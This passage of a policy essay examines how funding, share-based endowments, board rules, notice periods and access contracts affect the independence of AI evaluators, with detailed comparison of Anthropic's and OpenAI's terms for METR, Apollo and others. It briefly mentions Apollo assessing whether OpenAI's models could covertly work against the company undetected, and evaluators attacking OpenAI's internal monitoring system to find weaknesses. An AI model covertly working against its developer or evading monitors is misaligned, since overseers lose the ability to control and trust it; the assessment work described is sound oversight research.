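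Gruber (2026), a technology writer, was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". The institute responds that it controls its own standards, research and published results. Geoffrey Fowler, its head of public engagement, wrote that funders have no say over publications. He added that when he worked at *The Washington Post*, Jeff Bezos' ownership of the paper had not affected his criticism of Amazon. The institute also excludes current employees and affiliates of its funders from its board of advisers, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

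Those rules stop a funder from editing a report, but not from declining to give again. The institute lists its funders but not how much each gave, so the size of this risk is unclear. Suppose a developer gave $3 million a year, or 15% of the budget, and a harsh rating made it 50 percentage points more likely to withdraw three years of funding. The expected loss would be $4.5 million, nearly a quarter of the institute's annual budget. Fowler's comparison is imperfect because an owner who closed a newspaper to punish it would lose the newspaper, whereas a donor who stops giving saves money.

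Common Sense Media's record is somewhat encouraging. It had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, and both developers still funded the new institute. But it published those ratings before the institute had any funding to lose. It also rated Google's product for schools "high risk" and xAI's Grok "unacceptable", and neither company is on the list of funders. With so few products, the ratings can't show whether funders are treated more leniently. A better test will come when the institute rates a funder's new model shortly before that funder decides whether to renew its funding.

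### An endowment made of one developer's shares

Suppose a developer's founder gives the example institute $1.25 billion of shares in the company, and other donors give $1.25 billion in a broad mix of investments. The table shows how the institute's spending would change with the developer's share price if the other investments kept their value.

| Change in the developer's share price | Value of the endowment | Annual spending at 4% |
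|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 billion | $100 million |
| Falls 1% | $2.49 billion | $99.5 million |
| Falls 10% | $2.38 billion | $95 million |
| Falls 60% | $1.75 billion | $70 million |
| Doubles | $3.75 billion | $150 million |

A 60% fall would cut spending by 30%. The cut could be larger, because such a fall would probably come with a wider drop in technology shares. If the other investments lost 20% at the same time, spending would fall to $60 million.

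The smaller fall creates the sharper conflict of interest. If the institute published a finding that lowered the share price by 1%, it would lose $12.5 million. An ordinary donor can decide not to punish the evaluator for a finding, but this loss would follow automatically from the fall in price. It is two and a half times the $5 million ceiling suggested earlier for any one funder. To keep the loss from a 1% fall within that ceiling, the institute could hold at most $500 million of the shares. If it thought a serious finding could lower the price by 10%, it could hold only $50 million.

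Staff might also be biased against rivals of the developer whose shares the institute holds, because a damaging report on a rival could increase the endowment's value.

Epoch nevertheless includes semiconductor and AI companies in its diversified portfolio, because gains would increase its capacity when its work matters most. This makes sense as insurance. If AI advances quickly, an evaluator will face higher salaries and more models to test, and the shares will probably have risen too. But the argument supports holding shares across the whole industry. If the institute spread its $1.25 billion equally over 25 companies, a 1% fall in any one of them would cost it $500,000.

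### The UL precedent

*We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) presents UL as a model for the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Reed leads. UL has set standards and tested electrical products since 1894. Reed writes that after UL introduced tougher standards for hairdryers in the early 1990s, deaths by electrocution fell from an average of 13 a year to a total of one over seven years. UL's standards body now draws much of its wealth from shares in a testing company.

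UL Standards & Engagement is a non-profit that writes safety standards. UL Solutions is a company that tests and certifies products, many of them against those standards. When UL Solutions went public in April 2024, the non-profit sold 33.8 million shares in the company at $28 each, raising about $946 million. The company received none of the proceeds, and the non-profit kept a majority of the votes. At a 4% annual spending rate, the proceeds could fund about $38 million of work a year.

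The non-profit owns shares in the tester, whereas the founder's gift in the example is a stake in a company being tested. If UL Solutions fails a dangerous heater, the heater's manufacturer bears most of the loss. The non-profit does have an incentive to write standards that require more testing than safety justifies, because extra tests increase UL Solutions' sales and therefore the value of the non-profit's shares. Excessive testing costs manufacturers money, but it is less worrying in a safety body than reluctance to find danger.

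The arrangement would probably work less well in AI. UL Solutions serves many thousands of manufacturers, so losing one would do it little harm. Suppose the example institute held $1.25 billion of shares in an AI testing company, and one developer provided a quarter of the company's sales. If a harsh report drove that developer away and the shares fell by 25%, the endowment would lose $312.5 million, far more than it would lose from a 1% fall in a developer's shares. UL is a good example of how shares can provide a lasting income, but an AI institute should copy its ownership structure only if the testing company has many customers.

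### Selling shares, blind management and unrelated donors

Selling donated shares immediately is the most complete remedy, because the institute then has no stake in the share price. The sale need not disturb the market. At a valuation of $965 billion, $1.25 billion of Anthropic's shares is about 0.13% of the company, and Transformer reports that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell. Restrictions on when holders can sell are a more likely obstacle. Private companies often control transfers of their shares, and existing shareholders usually have to wait some months after a stock market listing before they can sell.

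If a donor offers shares in an AI developer that can't be sold yet, the institute could instead accept a binding pledge of a fixed sum in cash. The donor would keep the shares until the rules allowed a sale and bear any fall in their price. If the donor insisted on giving the shares immediately, the institute could leave evaluations of that developer to others until it had sold the shares. Evaluators who used to work for a developer should also leave its evaluations to others until they have sold their equity, which Tech Policy Press notes they usually can't do straight away.

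An institute that sells early may miss a later rise in the share price. If the shares doubled after the sale, it would have $50 million a year less to spend than if it had kept them. That loss matters, but an evaluator exists to report on developers and can invest in other things.

Under blind management, an outside manager invests the endowment without telling the institute what it holds. This does little at first, because staff know which shares were donated and can guess that the manager still has some of them. It starts to work once the manager has had the time and freedom to sell. Blind management also helps evaluators who see unreleased models. If the developer's shares trade publicly, staff who also chose the investments could be accused of trading on secret information. A manager who never speaks to them avoids that problem. If a rule also bars the manager from holding shares in any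 developer the institute evaluates, staff don't have to guess whether the endowment holds them.

METR's arrangement for smaller gifts has a similar effect. According to its *Why donate?*, METR directs donors of cash or stock to the platform every.org, which passes gifts on in unrestricted batches. METR should therefore have little reason to care about the price of the shares a donor gave. Batching could also make it harder to check whether a donor works for a developer, so METR depends partly on donors obeying its rule.

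Having several donors helps only if their wealth comes from different sources. Five Anthropic shareholders who each gave $500 million would all have the same interest. Even a varied group can have hidden ties to the industry. The Audacious Project's backers include MacKenzie Scott and the Gates Foundation, whose fortunes came from Amazon and Microsoft, and both companies have invested in AI developers. These ties are much weaker than a founder's stake, and it would be unreasonable to refuse all such money.

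The number of donors matters most while an endowment is still growing. Suppose one donor promises $2.5 billion in five annual payments of $500 million. If a harsh finding after the first payment makes the donor 50 percentage points more likely to stop, the institute's expected loss is $1 billion, nearly seven times the $150 million at stake when a single developer pays the annual bill. An institute waiting for an endowment may therefore be less independent than one that never expected to receive one. A binding pledge that reduced the added chance to 2 percentage points would cut the expected loss to $40 million. Receiving the whole sum before publishing anything about a company in which the donor has a stake would be better still.

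### Whether a permanent institute would go stale

An endowment frees an evaluator to publish bad news, but it can also let the evaluator do bad work without losing its funding. A body that never has to ask for money can keep running tests that have become too easy for current models, or protect staff who have stopped learning. METR's best-known measure came close to saturation within a few years, so an AI institute could become outdated much faster than a university or a museum. Donors who review their grants can move the money to a better evaluator. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to fund its most important bets.

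A permanent endowment also spends slowly. At a 4% return, $2.5 billion can support $100 million of work a year indefinitely. If the capital were spent as well, it could support about $308 million a year for ten years. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more to an organisation than money received in two years, because hiring and planning take time. It also argues that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If both claims are right, a fund that never spends its capital is poorly suited to preparing for transformative AI.

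Defenders of endowments can reply that annual fundraising is a poor test of quality. Donors may reward an evaluator for being well known or agreeable, and few of them can judge whether a test of cyber skills is sound. Outside experts could scrutinize an endowed institute more strictly by repeating a sample of its tests and publishing a review every few years, and governments and companies would stop using its results if the work was bad. The institute could also still lose income if its methods were poor, provided that nobody with a stake in a developer judged the methods.

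The reply addresses accountability well but not timing. Nobody knows whether a separate evaluation institute will still be useful in 2060, and a donor who endows one permanently is betting that it will be. A fund of $811 million, planned to last ten years, would protect the example institute from donor pressure for most of that period at about a third of the cost of an endowment. The pressure would return as the money ran down, so the institute would need a decision about its future by about the seventh year, while it still had enough money to publish a finding that its next donor might dislike.

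## Boards, publication rights and exit terms

An evaluator without an endowment depends on funders who can withdraw their support. Rules in its constitution and contracts can reduce the conflicts of interest this creates, and some of these rules cost very little to adopt. They work best when they govern the institute's own board, staff and money. A developer's control over access to its unreleased models is harder to limit, because no other funder can supply them.

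### Who sits on the board

A funder with a seat on the board can vote on the budget, the choice of chief executive and whether the institute stays open. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded with universities and civil society groups, limits companies' power on its board. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The board began with six of each. Google and DeepMind share a seat, so their parent company gets one vote instead of two. The directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the outcome of individual projects.

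With six directors each, the companies cannot outvote the non-profits, but they would win seven to five if one non-profit director sided with them. Some non-profits also receive grants from technology companies. An evaluator should therefore count directors as independent only if no funder pays them or supports their organisation. This rule is stricter than the Health Effects Institute's ban on sponsors' current employees.

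Suppose the example institute has nine directors and its funders appoint four. If a simple majority can dismiss the head of evaluation, the funders need the vote of only one of the five independent directors. If dismissal takes seven votes, they need three. The independent directors should also choose their own successors. If the whole board chose them, the funders could win over one director and then control every later appointment.

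Recusal means that a director with a conflict of interest leaves the discussion, does not vote and ideally never receives the papers. A report on one developer also affects its competitors, so if four developers each appointed one director to a nine-member board, all four directors would have to leave. The rules should let the remaining five make a valid decision. If the board needed seven directors present, the four could block a decision by recusing themselves.

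### Rules on money and staff

Partnership on AI treats its primary corporate funding as general support, which companies cannot earmark for a particular project. A company therefore cannot pay only for research it likes, and to stop funding one awkward study it would have to withdraw its whole contribution. This would be more conspicuous but would also do more damage. Company partners contribute annually, so they can reconsider every year. The rule refers only to "primary" corporate funding, and it is unclear what other corporate money the organisation might accept.

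A cap on one funder's share can cost an institute more than it saves. Suppose the example institute has $60 million a year from other sources and one funder offers $40 million a year. A 25% cap would limit that funder to $20 million of an $80 million total. If an adverse finding makes the funder 50 percentage points more likely to leave, with three years of funding at stake, the cap reduces the expected loss from $60 million to $30 million. But the institute gives up $60 million over the same three years. It would do better to accept the full $40 million each year, spend half of it and save the rest. After two years, its reserve would equal a full year of the funder's contribution.

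Separating fundraising from evaluation means evaluators don't ask for money and fundraisers don't see draft reports. A fundraiser who knew a harsh report was coming might ask for softer wording, or for a delay until the funder had renewed. Staff who negotiate access with developers should stay out of drafting for the same reason. The chief executive will usually know about both the fundraising and the drafts, so the head of evaluation should have the final say on publication.

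A ban on shares should cover holdings in individual developers but not broad investment funds. An evaluator with $500,000 of one developer's shares loses $5,000 if the price falls 1%, but only $100 if the same sum is in a fund with 2% of its money in that developer. The ban should also cover unexercised share options and holdings in a spouse's name, since either would give the evaluator much the same financial interest.

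A waiting period stops evaluators from going straight to work for a developer they have just assessed. The example institute could require 12 months and pay leavers half their $394,000 salary while they wait. If ten people a year left for developers, this would cost about $2 million, or 2% of the budget. California law voids most contracts that stop people from changing jobs. An institute there might instead ask developers to promise not to hire its evaluators for a year, though a court might not enforce that either.

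If an institute publishes its contracts, outsiders can check which of these protections exist. It can black out technical details and still publish the price, the length of the agreement, the notice period and the developer's rights over the report. The Indian Express reports that some contracts stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A reader who doesn't know about such a clause can't tell whether a report is short because the evaluator found little or because the developer withheld consent.

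### Anthropic's terms for METR

In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by newer evaluators.

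On 15 October Anthropic announced terms for METR that broadly fit this description. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Neither account mentions a list of approved interviewees. The day before the announcement, METR had called for private staff interviews, but it is unclear whether Anthropic agreed to them.

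Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope and limits of its access.

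METR is in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Starting new evaluators in the lowest tier gives Anthropic time to learn whether they can protect its secrets, but it also gives them a reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio is writing that review while the decision is pending. An annual contract creates similar pressure through funding. Anthropic could reduce the pressure from the tier system by publishing the criteria for moving up and letting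 an outsider apply them.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said such access was rare and hoped it would become standard. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's objection is serious because the right to publish is of little use if nobody has time to read the documents.

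Anthropic redacted information it considered commercially sensitive from METR's November review, a broader category than the examples reported in October. It is unclear whether the October terms governed that review. Either way, an evaluator that accepts "narrow" redactions should have its contract list every permitted ground for them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

ITPro reports that OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give outside assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, including unfinished models and source code. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's terms for METR. Most of the detail comes from thezvi, Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire do not appear to have published any payment terms.

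| Evaluator and developer | Access | Interviews | Redactions | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Staff encouraged to share information | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | No veto | None |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run | No terms reported | Confidential information | After redaction | None |
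| Apollo at OpenAI | Material relevant to four agreed claims | Approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence | Two reports | Not public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Approved researchers | Confidential information | No public results on internal-only models | Not public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models | No terms reported | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses | Not public |

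The agreements also differ in length and scope. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and the two sides plan to follow it with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

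Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the company would notice. OpenAI chooses the staff Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavourable. The same limit applies to redactions in the published reports.

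Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a safety monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's records. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report the employee's claim. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken rumours, but it can also suppress a true account that no records support.

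Critics mainly object that OpenAI promised more access than it gave. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's own *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessment. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

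thezvi welcomes the four assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, though much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's and the assessors' own announcements.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo has reservations about its own agreement. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks evaluators should be able to share results with a suitable outside audience even when a developer objects. Apollo still called the pilot an ambitious first step.

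Assessors with narrow access can produce useful criticism. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. But they can only find problems where the developer lets them look.

### The power to withdraw access

METR takes no fee from OpenAI or Anthropic, so fees can't explain why its freedom to report differs between them. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) said there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions in response to their review. It also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public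 information. Five months later, OpenAI's new terms let METR publish after redactions. By then Anthropic had given METR far wider access and had no veto over its findings.

The comparison shows that an evaluator with the same policy on payment can have very different rights depending on its access agreement. It doesn't establish why the terms improved, because these were different assessments and public pressure on OpenAI had grown since June.

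METR has also described how its need for access affects its decisions. In its early 2026 review of four developers, it let each company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the release of its non-public information. METR said its working relationships influenced this choice and how readily it challenged redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims, though it said these were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

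The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was similar. METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They then edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions, but said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Evaluators have little reason to invent such admissions, so this is good evidence that access creates pressure, though much weaker evidence that the pressure changed a conclusion.

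Suppose the example institute tests 20 models a year, five from each of four developers. A developer that pays nothing could still end a quarter of the tests by withdrawing access to its models. Another donor could replace lost money, but not that access. If an adverse finding made withdrawal 50 percentage points more likely, the institute would expect to lose 7.5 more of the 60 evaluations it had planned over three years.

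Developers have reason to keep giving an evaluator access. They want credible evaluations, and a company that had publicly promised openness would look bad if it expelled an evaluator after a harsh report. The risk to its reputation deters a developer only if people would find out, so an access agreement should let the evaluator announce at once that its access has been ended or reduced. The agreement could also guarantee access for a fixed period and allow suspension only for a security breach that a third party confirms within a few days.

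### Notice periods, reserves and closure

A notice period sets how long a funder must keep paying after it decides to leave. The table compares two notice periods for a funder that gives the example institute $40 million a year. It assumes that three years of funding are at stake and that the funder's chance of leaving rises by 50 percentage points.

| | 30 days' notice | 24 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
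| Payment after notice | $3.3 million | $80 million |
| Funding lost over three years | $116.7 million | $40 million |
| Expected loss from an adverse finding | $58 million | $20 million |
| Reserve needed to keep the full budget for a year | $36.7 million | None |

With 30 days' notice, the institute would have to replace the money or cut 40% of its budget almost immediately. With 24 months, it could finish its current work and look for another funder. Even then, the expected loss is four times the $5 million ceiling suggested earlier. Meeting that ceiling through notice alone would require 33 months' notice. The notice period should also cover access, or a developer could keep paying for two years while refusing to show the institute any models.

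Funders may object to paying for two years of work they no longer want. The contract could release a company that becomes insolvent but should not release one because it dislikes a report. A funder that can't commit two years ahead, such as an agency with an annual budget, could pay into the institute's reserve instead.

If the example institute saved $5 million a year, it would need more than seven years to build a $36.7 million reserve. The independent directors should control the reserve, because funders' directors could otherwise vote against using it to replace the money lost when a funder leaves.

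The contract must also specify what happens to data and equipment. The institute should own its tests outright and return or delete a developer's confidential records when the relationship ends. However, it may need some of those records to defend a published finding, so an independent custodian could keep them sealed for five years and open them only if somebody formally disputed the report. The institute is safest owning any equipment it can't work without. If a funder lends it processors, it should have the right to keep using them until the notice period ends.

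No single funder should be able to close the institute. On the nine-member board described above, closure could require seven votes, including at least four of the five independent directors. Before the institute closes, the board should also have to publish all finished findings and let staff complete any assessment that was under way when a funder gave notice. Otherwise a funder could suppress an unwelcome report by forcing the institute to shut.

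### A finding that delays a funder's product

Suppose the developer that gives the example institute $40 million a year is three weeks from launching a model. Evaluators find that the model's safeguards don't stop users from getting help with a biological weapon. Fixing the problem would take a month and, as in the levy example, cost about $500 million in lost sales.

Inside the institute, the rules work fairly well. The developer's director leaves the discussion, the fundraisers don't see the draft, and the evaluators own no shares in the developer. If the developer gives notice in anger that it is leaving, it still owes $80 million over the next two years.

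But the delay would cost the developer more than 12 times its annual contribution, so it would still want to stop the report. If the developer had to approve publication, as Anthropic does in its lowest tier, it could withhold approval until after the launch. A fixed time limit on the developer's review would prevent this. METR gave developers one week to comment on the draft of its early 2026 report. With the same limit, the example institute would publish two weeks before the planned launch. The developer could reasonably insist on removing details that would help someone build a weapon, but not on removing the conclusion that the safeguards had failed.

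Publication would not itself delay the launch, because the developer decides when to launch unless a regulator steps in. Developers sometimes accept delays. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. The group notes that details of these cases are lacking. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so its experience is weak evidence of how a developer would treat an outsider.

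In May 2026, METR criticized Anthropic, partly over the sample size of a staff survey. This is only a partial test of METR's independence, because the model was already on sale and no launch date depended on the outcome.

The institute would also need access to the repaired model to check whether the new safeguards work. Its contract should guarantee this retest even if the developer has given notice. After the notice period, the developer could refuse to show the institute its next model, and only a law requiring access could prevent that.
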